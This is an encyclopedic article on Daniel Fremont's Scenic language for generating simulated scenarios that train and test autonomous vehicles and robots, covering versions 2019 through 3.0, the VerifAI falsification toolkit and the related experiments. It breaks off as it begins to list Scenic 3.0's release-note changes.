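# Daniel Fremont and the development of the Scenic language since 2019

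## Fremont and the 2019 version of Scenic

Scenic is an open-source programming language for describing the surroundings in which a self-driving car, an aircraft or a robot operates. Engineers use it to train and test such machines in simulation. A Scenic program describes a kind of situation, such as bumper-to-bumper traffic, and a sampler generates as many concrete examples as the user asks for. Daniel Fremont, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, led its design and is its main maintainer. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) presented the language in *Scenic*, a paper at the programming languages conference PLDI in June 2019.

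### Fremont's part in the project

Fremont works in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify systems and prove that they meet their specifications. He studied mathematics and physics at MIT and earned a doctorate in Logic and the Methodology of Science at UC Berkeley. He is now an associate professor at UC Santa Cruz.

In his 2019 thesis under Sanjit Seshia, *Algorithmic Improvisation*, Fremont studied how to build systems that behave randomly but still have formal guarantees. On his website, he gives the example of a patrol drone. A hard constraint requires every route to visit all five locations, never the same one twice in a row, with at most three visits before a recharge. A soft constraint requires the drone to visit each location exactly once 80% of the time. A randomness constraint limits how predictable the drone may be, and in the demonstration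 no route had a probability above about 1 in 2,000. Scenic came out of this work, and its programs also contain hard and soft conditions.

*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the longer journal article that followed the conference paper, lists who did what. Fremont and Seshia conceived the language and its applications. Fremont led the design, with guidance from Seshia and input from the other authors, and wrote the implementation. Shromona Ghosh and Tommaso Dreossi developed some of the algorithms that speed up sampling. Xiangyu Yue connected Scenic to the video game the team used as a simulator. Dreossi and Fremont designed the experiments in the game and ran them with Yue. Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia supervised the project. According to Scenic's *Credits*, it began in Seshia's research group at Berkeley.

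The project reflects a view that Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) set out in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*: any formal analysis has to begin with models of the system, its environment and its specifications. A car can be proved safe only under stated conditions, and the environment model defines those conditions. This model is hard to write for a car that recognizes objects with a neural network, because a camera image has millions of dimensions. They therefore prefer to reason about the positions of objects instead of pixels. Even then, placing objects uniformly at random does not work, because a program that scatters 12 cars over a road this way will produce cars that face sideways and cars that overlap.

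In principle, an engineer could combine the environment model with the system and prove properties of the result. The experiments in the 2019 paper only test and retrain a neural network, without proving anything about it. On his research page at UC Santa Cruz, Fremont still describes moving from testing to full verification as an aim. According to UCSC OSPO's *Scenic*, a 2026 page from the university's open-source office, the project's longer-term goal is a common representation for the whole design lifecycle of AI-based physical systems.

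### One program: the badly parked car

Suppose an engineer wants pictures of a badly parked car as seen from another car on the road. In the 2019 syntax this takes four short statements, plus the import of a world model, the library that defines what a car is and where the roads run. The program begins with

`ego = Car`

which creates the ego, the object from whose viewpoint Scenic defines everything else. Here it carries the camera. The program gives no position for it, so the default from the world model applies: a uniformly random point on the road, facing the way traffic flows there. Next comes

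`spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb`

which picks a random point on whatever stretch of curb the ego can see. An oriented point has a heading as well as a position, and this one points along the road. The statement

`badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * (10, 20) deg`

chooses an angle between 10 and 20 degrees and turns it left or right with equal chance. Finally,

`Car left of spot by 0.5, facing badAngle relative to roadDirection`

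places the parked car half a meter to the left of the spot, at the bad angle.

Each run of the program produces one scene, an arrangement of objects with every position and property fixed. The program as a whole describes a scenario, which is a probability distribution over scenes. Scenic is a probabilistic programming language because a statement such as the one for `badAngle` specifies a range of values and their probabilities, and the computer picks a value for each scene.

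The phrases `left of spot by 0.5` and `facing badAngle relative to roadDirection` are specifiers. A specifier fixes one or more properties of an object and may depend on other properties. To put the car's near side half a meter from the curb, Scenic needs the car's width, because an object's position is its center. The width depends on the car's model. The heading depends on the position, because the road direction varies from place to place. Scenic builds a graph of these dependencies and sorts it to find an order for evaluating the properties: model, width, position, heading. The user can therefore write the two phrases in either order, or add `with model BUS` at the end, and the vehicle will still be half a meter from the curb. In an ordinary object-oriented language, the programmer would have to compute the position from the width by hand or write a separate constructor for every combination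 of properties.

Some combinations of specifiers cannot be evaluated in any order. `Car left of 0 @ 0, facing roadDirection` is an error because a bare coordinate pair has no orientation, so "left" depends on the car's heading, which in turn depends on the car's position. The parked car avoids this circular dependency only because `spot` already has an orientation. It is also an error for two specifiers to set the same property if neither can be overridden by the other.

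### Hard and soft requirements

By default, Scenic requires that all objects lie inside the workspace, that they do not intersect, and that the ego can see them. The two cars will therefore never overlap in a scene generated from the program, even though no statement in it forbids them to.

These built-in conditions can shift a distribution in ways that are not obvious from the program text. For example, suppose a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide is parked on a straight road with its center 1.5 m from the curb. At an angle of 20 degrees to the road, its nearest corner reaches 2.25 × sin 20° + 1 × cos 20°, or about 1.71 m, toward the curb, so it crosses the curb. If the workspace ends there, Scenic discards that scene, and the steeper angles are missing from the results.

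Users add their own conditions with `require`. The hard requirement `require car2 can see ego` keeps only scenes in which the ego lies inside the view cone of a second car. A soft requirement, such as `require[0.5] car2 can see ego`, should hold in at least half of the scenes. Fremont and colleagues suggest using soft requirements to make sure that enough images in a training set meet some condition, for instance that at least 90% show a car on the right side of the road.

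Scenic implements the soft version by enforcing the condition with probability 0.5 and otherwise ignoring it. The guarantee holds only if this random choice stays fixed while the sampler looks for a valid scene. In the paper's formal semantics, a failed run is discarded along with its random choice, so the share of scenes that meet the condition can fall below half. For example, if the condition holds in 10% of unrestricted draws and the random choice is made afresh for each draw, the sampler accepts 55% of draws (5% with the condition enforced and 50% without). The condition holds in only 10 of every 55 accepted draws, or 18%.

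### How Scenic finds valid scenes

Scenic's basic method for generating scenes is rejection sampling. The sampler draws a complete scene at random and checks it against the requirements. If the scene breaks one, the sampler discards it and draws another. The accepted scenes follow exactly the distribution that the program and its requirements define.

The drawback is that invalid draws are wasted. If a share p of all draws is valid, the first valid one comes at draw number k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, and a scene takes 1/p draws on average, or 200 draws when p = 0.005. If p = 0, the program never stops. In the experience of Fremont and colleagues, all reasonable scenarios needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds.

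Pruning reduces the waste by ruling out in advance positions that would always be rejected. The simplest kind uses containment. Let R be the region from which the program draws an object's center, C the region that must contain the whole object, and r a lower bound on the distance from the center to the edge of the object. Scenic shrinks C inward by r and draws the center only from the part of R inside the smaller region, R ∩ erode(C, r). On a road 7 m wide, a car 2 m wide must have its center in the middle 5 m. Scenic would have rejected any other position because part of the car would be off the road, so pruning doesn't change the distribution of scenes. If pruning keeps a share s of the original positions, the average number of draws falls from 1/p to s/p.

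Scenic can also prune by orientation. If a program requires two cars to be within a certain distance of each other and at a certain relative heading, the sampler can skip every piece of road that has no suitably oriented piece close enough. A related method uses the width of a group of cars. Together these methods could cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more. They require that an `if` in a 2019 Scenic program not depend on a random value, because the sampler needs the structure of the scene before it draws anything.

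An engineer can use the resulting scenes as training data or as starting points for falsification, the search for a simulation run in which a system violates its specification. The search usually scores each run with a robustness value, the margin by which the run satisfies the specification, which is negative if the run violates it. If a car must stay 2 m away from a parked car but gets as close as 1.5 m, the robustness value is −0.5.

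### The Grand Theft Auto V experiments

The team tested Scenic on a car detector, using the video game Grand Theft Auto V to turn scenes into images. The game is closed-source and has no format for describing scenes, so Yue's plugin, based on the earlier tool DeepGTAV, calls the game's internal functions to create the cars and set the camera, time of day and weather.

The game does not supply an explicit map either, so the team made an approximate one by using edge detection to find the curbs in a bird's-eye picture of the game world. Errors in this map put some cars on sidewalks and medians, and the team had to remove those images by hand. Scenic's guarantee that every car stands on the road therefore depended on the map's accuracy.

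The detector was squeezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in an image. Its precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real car, and its recall is the share of real cars that it finds. For a first test, Fremont and his coauthors trained the network on 4,000 images from very general Scenic programs. Its precision was 85.7% on scenes at noon in sunshine and 72.8% on scenes at midnight in rain.

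The main experiment concerned cars that partly hide one another. As a baseline, the authors took 5,000 images from Driving in the Matrix, a data set that other researchers had made by capturing screenshots while the game's own AI drove around at random. They then made a second kind of set by replacing 250 of these images, or 5%, with Scenic images of one car partly behind another. They trained the network eight times on each kind of set, with a different random selection of images each time.

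| Training images | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars | Precision, original test set | Recall, original test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the Matrix only | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 |
| 5% replaced with overlapping cars | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by about six points, and performance on the original test set did not drop. The spreads are wide, though, and the precision ranges before and after the change overlap. Average precision, a second measure, rose more clearly, from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2. In another version of the experiment, both kinds of image came from Scenic. Recall on overlapping cars rose from 82.1 ± 1.4 to 90.1 ± 1.8 when overlapping cars made up 30% of the training set, again with no loss on ordinary two-car scenes.

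So the improvement is probably real, but the experiment measured it only on images rendered by Grand Theft Auto V. The test set of overlapping cars came from the same Scenic program as the 250 replacements. The experiment did not measure whether the retrained network does better on photographs of real streets.

The authors also used Scenic for debugging. They started from one image in which the network, trained on the 4,000 general images, mistook a single car for three. They wrote nine variations of the scene, each holding some features fixed and varying others, and tested the network on 150 images from each. Precision rose to 80.3% when the car's model and color changed but reached only 50.5% when only the background changed, so the background was not the main problem. Further variations suggested that the problem was cars close to the camera, seen at a shallow angle.

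Fremont and his colleagues then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images with Scenic images of close cars. Precision on the general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Ordinary image augmentation lowered precision to 78.7%, but this is a rather weak comparison, since all 400 of its images were cropped, flipped and blurred versions of a single misclassified picture. A Scenic program that also kept the shallow angle fixed raised precision to only 84.0%, perhaps because the network overfitted to the narrow range of views. The paper reports no spread over repeated runs for these figures, so the smaller differences may be noise.

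### What the 2019 version could not describe

A program in the 2019 version of Scenic describes a single moment. It can place a badly parked car at the curb, but it cannot make that car pull out as the ego car approaches. This is enough for a detector that looks at one image at a time, but not for describing how other drivers react to a car that has to brake or steer.

Scenic's world is also two-dimensional. A position has two coordinates and a heading is a single angle, so a program cannot put one road above another or tilt a car on a slope. Scenic treats every object as a rectangle, whatever shape the simulator later draws. An object counts as visible if it lies within a certain distance and angle of the viewer, even if another object blocks the view. The scenario for overlapping cars therefore shifts the rear car sideways by 1.25 to 2.75 m to keep part of it in view.

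Fremont and colleagues listed both 3D scenes and scenarios that unfold over time as future work.

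## Scenic 2 and the journal article: agents that act over time

Scenic 2 extended the language to describe agents that act over time. Fremont and colleagues present it in the journal article that extends the 2019 paper. They submitted the article to *Machine Learning* in September 2020. It appeared online in February 2022 and is part of the journal's 2023 volume, so citations give different years for it.

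The article extends the conference paper with agents that act during a simulation, ways of combining scenarios, a pruning method that uses time as well as space, and a link to VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures. Edward Kim of UC Berkeley, who was not an author of the 2019 paper, designed and ran the new driving experiments and helped design and build the library for moving traffic. He and Fremont wrote the new text. Fremont was a guest editor of the special issue in which the article appeared but took no part in decisions about the article.

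According to Scenic's release notes, version 2.0.0 introduced agents that act over time and a prototype of the system for combining scenarios. The team finished that system in version 2.1.0.

### The parked car pulls out

In the 2019 version, the badly parked car stays at the curb. To make it move, the programmer writes a behavior, a routine that chooses an agent's actions at each time step. This one follows an example in Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios*, the tutorial for the new features:

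```
behavior PullOut():
    while (distance from self to ego) > 15:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

The word `self` refers to the car that runs the behavior. The programmer attaches the behavior by adding the specifier `with behavior PullOut` to the statement that creates the parked car.

At each time step, the loop compares the distance to the ego car with 15 m. While the ego is farther away, `wait` makes the parked car do nothing until the next step. Once the ego is close enough, `do` starts a second behavior, which steers the parked car along a lane. In the driving simulator CARLA, a step lasts 0.1 seconds by default. An ego car traveling at 10 m/s covers 1 m in that time, so the parked car starts to move when the distance is between 14 and 15 m.

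`FollowLaneBehavior` comes from Scenic's driving library. In simplified form, it is an endless loop that computes a throttle and a steering value and then runs

`take SetThrottleAction(throttle), SetSteerAction(steering)`

An action is an instantaneous operation, such as setting the steering angle or switching on the headlights. The `take` statement selects the actions for the current step and pauses the behavior until the next one. A `do` statement runs another behavior and returns only when that behavior ends, so it can last for many steps. Lane following never ends on its own, so the parked car keeps driving until the simulation stops. The programmer can set a limit with `do FollowLaneBehavior() for 30 seconds`, or with `until` and a condition.

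Behaviors can also make random choices while the simulation runs. In one example from the article, a car picks a random threshold distance between 4 and 7 m when its behavior starts, and brakes whenever a pedestrian comes closer than that. While braking, it picks a new random braking strength at every step. The 2019 rule that an `if` must not depend on a random value still holds for the code that sets up the scene, but not inside behaviors.

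### Interrupts

Shenoy, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving*, wrote a version of the parked-car scenario in which the ego car reacts too. It follows its lane, but switches to collision avoidance when any object comes too close. Scenic expresses this with an interrupt, which adds a complication to an existing behavior without changing that behavior's code. A more elaborate driver might look like this:

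```
behavior CarefulDrive():
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when self.distanceToNextObstacle() < 30:
        do PassingBehavior()
    interrupt when self.timeToCollision() < 3:
        do CollisionAvoidance()
```

Scenic first runs the block under `try` and checks both conditions at every time step. When one becomes true, Scenic suspends lane following and runs the code under that condition. A later clause has priority over an earlier one and can interrupt it.

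Suppose the ego car is passing a slow truck when the parked car pulls out, and the time to collision drops below three seconds. Scenic suspends the passing maneuver and runs collision avoidance. When that ends, the passing maneuver resumes where it left off, and lane following resumes only after the car has finished passing. A programmer who does not want the old behavior to resume can use an `abort` statement to exit the whole `try` block.

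Interrupts can also be nested, with the outer ones taking priority. A programmer can therefore take `CarefulDrive` from a library and wrap it in a new behavior that brakes for five seconds in a certain area, whatever the car is doing.

### Guards and requirements

Some behaviors make sense only in certain situations, which the programmer can specify as guards. Scenic checks a precondition when the behavior starts. For example, a behavior for merging into a lane can require that the car is on the same road as the lane but not yet in the lane. Scenic checks an invariant when the behavior starts and again whenever it resumes. Lane following can have the invariant `self in road`. If a car swerves onto the shoulder to avoid a crash and is still there when lane following resumes, it violates the invariant.

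By default, Scenic discards the simulation when a guard fails. This can be a problem in safety testing, because a near-crash that forces a car off the road may be what the engineer is looking for. To keep the simulation, the programmer can catch the violation and start a recovery behavior that steers the car back onto the road.

Requirements can now also apply over the course of a simulation. `require always` means that a condition must hold in every time step, and `require eventually` means that it must hold in at least one. For example, with `require eventually ego in intersection`, Scenic keeps only the simulations in which the ego car reaches an intersection. For conditions that depend on the order of events, the programmer writes a monitor, a routine that runs alongside the simulation and isn't tied to any agent.

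A requirement describes which situations the engineer wants to see and does not test the system. If an engineer wrote "the ego never comes within 5 m of another car" as a `require always` statement, Scenic would discard every run in which the ego came that close. Safety rules like this belong in the specification that VerifAI checks.

### Combining scenarios

A programmer can give a scenario a name and reuse it inside another one. A named scenario can have a `setup` block, which creates objects and defines requirements, and a `compose` block, which runs other scenarios. Fremont and colleagues give the example of `ParkedCar`, which puts a car on the shoulder at an adjustable distance from the curb.

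The statement `do ParkedCar(), ParkedCar(0.5)` runs two copies in parallel. With the ego, this makes three cars, and Scenic ensures as usual that they do not overlap. Two `do` statements on successive lines run one scenario after the other. The first scenario needs a time limit or some other end condition, because `ParkedCar` would otherwise run forever. Cars can appear suddenly when a new scenario starts mid-simulation, so the authors suggest requiring that the ego cannot see the new car at first.

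Scenic can also choose at random. The statement

`do choose RedLightRunner, Jaywalker, ParkedCar`

checks the preconditions of all three scenarios and runs one of those that are possible at that moment. If the road has no shoulder, `ParkedCar` drops out and the other two have a chance of one half each. In Scenic's *Composing Scenarios*, the corresponding page of the manual, there is also a weighted form. If the red-light runner has weight 2 and the others weight 1, its probability is 2/4 when all three are possible and 2/3 when the road has no shoulder. With `do shuffle`, Scenic runs all of the scenarios in random order. It discards the simulation if none of the remaining ones can run.

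An inner scenario sometimes has to change an agent that already exists. For example, the ego may be following another car when the inner scenario makes a parked car pull out in front of that lead car. If the lead car's behavior cannot handle this, an `override` statement gives the car a different behavior. The old behavior resumes when the inner scenario ends.

### What a program with behaviors means

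A 2019 program defines a distribution over scenes. For a program with behaviors, Fremont and colleagues define each sample as a pair: an initial scene s₀ and a policy π. The policy is a function from the history of scenes to the agents' next actions, and it may involve random choices:

a(t) = π(s₀, s₁, …, s(t))

The simulator then computes the next scene from the current one and the actions:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

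Here f stands for the simulator's physics, which Scenic does not model. This lets the same language work for cars, aircraft and underwater vehicles. It also means a program does not determine a car's path, since the same steering command might cause a skid in one simulator and a clean turn in another.

The policy works through a fixed procedure at every time step:

1. Scenic runs the `compose` blocks of all active scenarios for one step. If the main scenario has finished or has met one of its termination conditions, Scenic sets a flag to end the simulation.
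2. It checks all `require always` conditions.
3. It runs all monitors for one step. A monitor can also set the flag.
4. If the flag is set, Scenic checks that every `require eventually` condition held at some point. If so, the simulation ends and counts as valid.
5. Otherwise, Scenic runs each agent's behavior until it reaches a `take` or a `wait`, and collects the actions.
6. A behavior can set the flag too, so Scenic repeats the check in step 4.
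7. Scenic sends the actions to the simulator, which advances by one time step and returns the new positions, speeds and other properties.

If a requirement fails at any point, Scenic discards the simulation. It uses a flag instead of stopping at once because a requirement might still fail later in the same step. Scenic's *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios* gives a slightly different order for the released software, with the `require always` check before the `compose` blocks.

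Fremont and colleagues give formal rules only for still scenes, in the appendix to their 2020 preprint, so this procedure serves as the definition for agents that act over time. It is still more specific than the corresponding part of OpenSCENARIO 2, an industry standard for describing driving scenarios. In that standard, ASAM's *7.6 Semantics* defines which recorded runs fit a scenario but not how to choose the next step of a run.

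### Discarded simulations

Because the simulator computes the physics, Scenic cannot compute in advance whether a run will meet its requirements. It has to start the simulation and discard the run if a requirement fails. This is still rejection sampling, but a failed attempt now uses simulation time as well as a random draw. Violating a `require always` condition can end the run early, while a failed `require eventually` condition can be detected only at the end.

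Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) write in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* that one simulation takes a minute or more in some scenarios. If each run takes one minute and a tenth of runs meet the requirements, getting a valid run takes ten minutes on average.

Retrying can also distort the distribution. In Scenic 2, the function that runs simulations tried up to 100 times from the same starting scene by default. Suppose two starting scenes are equally likely, and every run from the first is valid but only one in ten from the second is. If Scenic drew a new scene after each failure, about 91% of valid runs would start from the first scene. With up to 100 tries from the same scene, the second scene almost always yields a valid run, so each scene accounts for about half of the valid runs. Scenic's developers later cut the default to a single try, reasoning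 that runs from the same scene may well keep failing in the same way.

Reachability pruning avoids some of the wasted simulations. Suppose an object must enter a region R within a time T, and its speed never exceeds S. It can travel at most

D = S × T

so Scenic can rule out every starting position farther than D from R. A car limited to 12 m/s that must enter an intersection within 10 seconds has to start within 12 × 10 = 120 m of it. If the program would otherwise place the car at random along the last 1,000 m of road before the intersection, pruning removes 88% of the starting positions, all of which would have led to failed runs.

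The bound is only a necessary condition, since a car that starts 119 m away still fails if it slows down for a moment. When the car also has to stay on the road, Scenic can rule out more positions by measuring the distance along the road instead of in a straight line.

The article measures the work of sampling only for still scenes and gives no count of discarded simulations. The sampler still never stops if the requirements cannot be met. The article suggests trying Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move from one sample to the next instead of starting afresh, but notes that the unknown physics makes standard techniques harder to apply.

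### VerifAI

Scenic generates situations, and VerifAI looks for the ones in which a system fails. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presented the toolkit in the same year as the conference paper on Scenic. The user supplies the system, a model of its environment and a specification. VerifAI picks values for whatever can vary, such as positions and speeds, and runs the case in a simulator, which it treats as a black box. It then computes a robustness value and stores any failure in an error table, which the user can search for patterns.

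In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones, using a neural network to judge the distance to the cones. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the color of the vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car then changed lanes too late and crashed.

A Scenic program can let VerifAI choose the values of certain parameters, without requiring a fixed distribution. VerifAI's passive samplers choose values without using earlier results, while its active samplers use those results to concentrate on values that led to failures or came close. Active sampling finds failures faster, but the share of failing runs no longer estimates how often the system fails in the original scenario.

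The first version of VerifAI worked with a version of Scenic that had no behaviors. Viswanadha and colleagues added full support for behaviors. They also ran five simulations at once and completed 2.7 to 5 times as many runs in the same time across seven driving scenarios.

Their new sampler divides the range of each parameter into buckets. It then draws from the bucket with the highest value of

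Q = μ + √(2 ln t / n)

where μ is the share of failures among the draws from that bucket, n is the number of those draws and t is the number of draws overall. The second term favors buckets that the sampler has rarely tried. After 100 draws, a bucket with 40% failures in 50 draws scores 0.83, and one with 20% failures in 5 draws scores 1.56, so the sampler tries the second bucket next.

The sampler can also handle several safety rules with an order of priority. Viswanadha and colleagues tested it on an ego car that had to keep 5 m away from each of five other cars at an intersection. With a priority order and parallel simulations, it found violations of all five rules. An older sampler, which counted a run as a failure only if it broke all five rules together, found none.

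### The red-light experiment

Kim's main experiment for the journal article used Scenic and VerifAI on a complete driving agent in CARLA. The ego car approaches an intersection to turn right, and its light turns green. Another car on the crossing road then runs its red light. The other car slows down if a vehicle is in front of it, but the ego car still has to decide whether to yield or turn.

Three things varied from run to run:

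- the distance between the two cars at which the light changed, from 10 to 30 m
- the speed of the crossing car, from 5 to 12 m/s
- the intersection, which Scenic picked at random from the four-way intersections on the map

The specification required the two cars to stay more than 5 m apart at all times, so the robustness value of a run was the smallest distance between them minus 5 m. Fremont and colleagues used the same Scenic code to run 2,000 simulations on each of two CARLA maps. The agent broke the rule in about 21% of runs on one map and 17% on the other.

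The distance at which the light changed mattered most, and most failures occurred when it was between 15 and 25 m. The agent also failed much more often at some intersections than at others, and most often where the roads had four lanes and the turning radius was about 6.5 m. In further tests at such intersections, the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same time, instead of one finishing its maneuver before the other.

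An engineer could act on this diagnosis. The percentages are less informative because they depend on the ranges chosen for the distance and the speed, and because a gap of less than 5 m is not necessarily a collision. The experiment also did not compare Scenic with another test method, so it does not measure whether Scenic finds such failures faster than hand-written tests would.

The agent was also fairly easy to make fail. It was an example script included with CARLA, and it had a planner and a controller but no perception, so its failures came from its driving decisions rather than from misread camera images.

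## Scenic 3.0: three-dimensional shapes and temporal requirements

Scenic 3.0, released in 2023, replaced the flat rectangles of earlier versions with three-dimensional shapes. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa et al., 2023) describes two failures that prompted the change. Scenic 2 could not generate a scene with a robot vacuum under a table, because their rectangles overlap when seen from above and Scenic counted this as a collision. It also labeled a car as visible when a building hid it from the camera. In earlier projects, engineers had to remove such images from their training data by hand.

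According to Scenic's credits page, Eric Vin, Matthew Rhea and Ellen Kalvan developed the 3D geometry. Shun Kashiwa developed the new parser and the support for temporal requirements.

### Positions and orientations

In the older versions, a single angle gave an object's heading. Scenic 3 uses three. Yaw turns the object left or right, pitch raises or lowers its nose, and roll tilts it sideways. Scenic applies them in this order, each relative to the result of the previous one, and starts from the object's parent orientation:

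orientation = parent × yaw × pitch × roll

Here × stands for combining rotations. By default, the parent orientation is that of the global coordinate system. For a badly parked car on a hill, it can be the orientation of the sloping road instead. A yaw of 15 degrees then turns the car within the plane of the road, so its wheels stay on the ground.

Some phrases that were clear in two dimensions become ambiguous in three. If an airplane is "facing toward" a runway below it, its nose may point down at the runway or stay level. In Scenic 3, `facing toward` sets only the yaw, and the new `facing directly toward` sets the pitch as well. In an example from the paper, a ball hangs 1.25 m above the ground, with a plane on the ground 2 m away on each side. The plane with `facing toward` stays level, while the one with `facing directly toward` tilts up by about 32 degrees.

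Scenic 3.0 also changed the meaning of the specifier `on`. In Scenic 2, it put an object's center at a random point of a region, which in three dimensions would sink a chair halfway into the floor. Each object now has a base point, and `on` places that point in the region instead. The base point is the bottom center of the object's bounding box by default, but a programmer can move it, for example to the center of a painting's back.

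A harder case is a chair that should stand on the floor underneath a tilted cube:

```
air_cube = new Object at (Range(-5,5), Range(-5,5), 3),
    facing (Range(0,360 deg), Range(0,30 deg), 0)
new Chair below air_cube
ego = new Chair below air_cube, on floor
```

The first chair hangs in the air directly under the cube and tilts with it. For the second chair, `below` and `on` both specify a position, which would have been an error in Scenic 2. In Scenic 3, `on` can modify a position that another specifier has set, so Scenic takes the point below the cube and projects it down onto the floor.

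Both specifiers also supply a parent orientation, so Scenic chooses between them by priority. Each specifier has a numbered priority for every property it sets, and the lower number takes precedence. For the parent orientation, `on` has priority 2 and `below` has priority 3, so the second chair takes its orientation from the floor and stands upright. The same mechanism lets a programmer put one car 10 m ahead of another on an uneven mountain road without pushing it into the slope.

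### Shapes and visibility

In Scenic 3.0, every object has a `shape` property, which can be a box, a sphere or any other 3D mesh (a surface made of triangles). Scenic uses the mesh to check for collisions, so a chair can be tucked under a table. Regions can also be meshes. For example, a program can use a mesh of an ocean to place a boat on the surface and a submarine in the volume below.

Scenic 3.0 also checks containment exactly. Scenic 2 checked only the corners of an object, so it would have accepted a long truck with its corners on the road and its middle over a traffic island.

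Scenic passes these computations to Trimesh, a Python library that calls the 3D programs Blender and OpenSCAD for several operations. The computations are slow, so Scenic runs quicker checks first. For instance, two objects cannot collide if the distance between their centers is greater than the sum of their largest radii, so Scenic can skip the exact computation. Vin and colleagues write that such shortcuts speed up sampling by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but they do not break this range down by scenario.

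To decide whether one object can see another, Scenic now traces rays from the viewer and checks whether any reaches the target before hitting anything else. Here too, it runs quick checks first. According to Scenic's documentation of the visibility functions, a target farther away than the viewer's visible distance counts as hidden, and a target that surrounds the viewer counts as visible. Scenic sends rays only in directions where they could hit the target.

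The user sets the density of the rays. At one ray per degree, neighboring rays are about 0.87 m apart at a distance of 50 m, so if only a narrow strip of a car shows between two buildings, all the rays may miss it, and Scenic will treat the car as hidden. Scenic should not treat a hidden car as visible as long as the simulator draws the same shapes that Scenic uses, since a ray can reach the car only along a clear line of sight. Doubling the density in both directions makes misses rarer but quadruples the number of rays.

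### Requirements in temporal logic

Scenic 2 had `require always` and `require eventually`, but users had to write a monitor for any requirement that depended on the order of events. Scenic 3 accepts any formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for conditions over time. The new operators are `next`, which refers to the following time step, and `until`. The formula `p until q` is true if `q` holds at some step and `p` holds at every step before it.

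LTL was originally a logic of infinite runs, whereas every simulation stops. Suppose a program requires that the ego car eventually enters an intersection, and the simulation ends after 300 steps without this happening. The car might have entered at step 301, so strictly speaking the run neither satisfies nor violates the formula. Scenic therefore uses RV-LTL, a variant for monitoring systems as they run, which has four truth values:

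- true: no continuation could make the formula false, as when the car has already entered the intersection
- false: no continuation could make it true, as when a condition under `always` has failed once
- presumably true: the formula holds if the run ends here, as when a condition under `always` has not failed so far
- presumably false: the formula fails if the run ends here, as when the car has not yet entered

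At the end of a simulation, "presumably false" has to count as a failure. Otherwise `require eventually` would never reject anything.

The journal article's example of a monitor shows what LTL can replace. Fremont and colleagues wanted cars A and B to enter an intersection before car C:

```
monitor carCEntersLast:
    seenA, seenB = False, False
    while not (seenA and seenB):
        require carC not in intersection
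        if carA in intersection:
            seenA = True
        if carB in intersection:
            seenB = True
        wait
```

Vin and colleagues cite this monitor as the long-winded alternative to a single statement in Scenic 3:

```
require (carA not in intersection and carB not in intersection
         until carC in intersection)
```

But this is a different property. It keeps A and B out of the intersection until C is in it, so A and B enter after C. The monitor's property takes two statements in LTL:

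```
require (carC not in intersection) until (carA in intersection)
require (carC not in intersection) until (carB in intersection)
```

It would be a mistake to merge these into one statement ending in `until (carA in intersection and carB in intersection)`, because A and B would then have to be in the intersection at the same time. The LTL version is still much shorter than the monitor, so the paper's point stands. The three versions judge runs as follows:

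| Cars that enter, in order | Monitor (A and B before C) | LTL (A and B before C) | LTL (A and B after C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | valid | valid | invalid |
| C, A, B | invalid | invalid | valid |
| only C | invalid | invalid | valid |
| none | valid | invalid | invalid |

The monitor and its LTL counterpart give different results for a run in which no car enters the intersection. The monitor accepts the run, because it loops until the simulation ends and its `require` never fails if C never enters. The LTL version requires A and B to enter at some point, so it ends as presumably false and Scenic discards the run. To get the monitor's result in this case, a programmer has to also accept runs that satisfy `always carC not in intersection`. The two versions also differ slightly in timing, since the monitor rejects a run in which C enters in the same step as the later of A and B, while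 the LTL version accepts it.

### The robot vacuum and the hidden car

Vin and his coauthors tried the new features in two case studies, both in the robotics simulator Webots. The first tested the default controller of the iRobot Create, a robot vacuum, which had to clean at least a third of a room within five minutes. A Scenic program generated the room, with three chairs tucked in around a dining table, a fourth chair lying on the floor, and a couch and coffee table with gaps about as wide as the vacuum. It also scattered toys over the floor.

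Fremont and his colleagues ran 25 simulations each with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 toys. The average robustness value, which measures how far a run is above or below the required coverage, clearly declined as the number of toys grew. With 16 toys, the vacuum failed in 11 of 25 runs (44%), so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%.

Unsurprisingly, a vacuum covers less of a cluttered room. The study is valuable mainly because Scenic 2 could not have generated these rooms, since the vacuum drives under the coffee table and toys lie under the dining table.

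In the second study, a car crosses an intersection in front of a self-driving car that must yield. Buildings along the crossing road block the view. The authors wanted the hardest cases for a perception system, those in which the crossing car stays hidden until it is close:

`require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75`

The result is a series of images, each labeled with whether the crossing car is visible. In the paper's example run, the car is hidden after 2 seconds, visible after 2.5 and 4 seconds, and hidden again after 4.5. Scenic 2 would have labeled the car as visible in the 2-second image.

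The study shows these sample images but reports no trained detector, so it does not measure whether the better labels improve perception. The requirement also does not guarantee that the crossing car ever comes into view, because a run in which the car stays behind buildings throughout is valid as long as it gets within 75 m.

### Changes that affect older programs

Earlier versions of Scenic relied on Python's own parser, which limited the syntax and often produced error messages that pointed to the wrong part of a program. Kashiwa's parser comes from a formal grammar that extends Python's. While writing the grammar, the team discovered ambiguities in the language and changed the syntax to remove them.

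As a result, some older programs no longer run. Scenic's release notes list the main changes:

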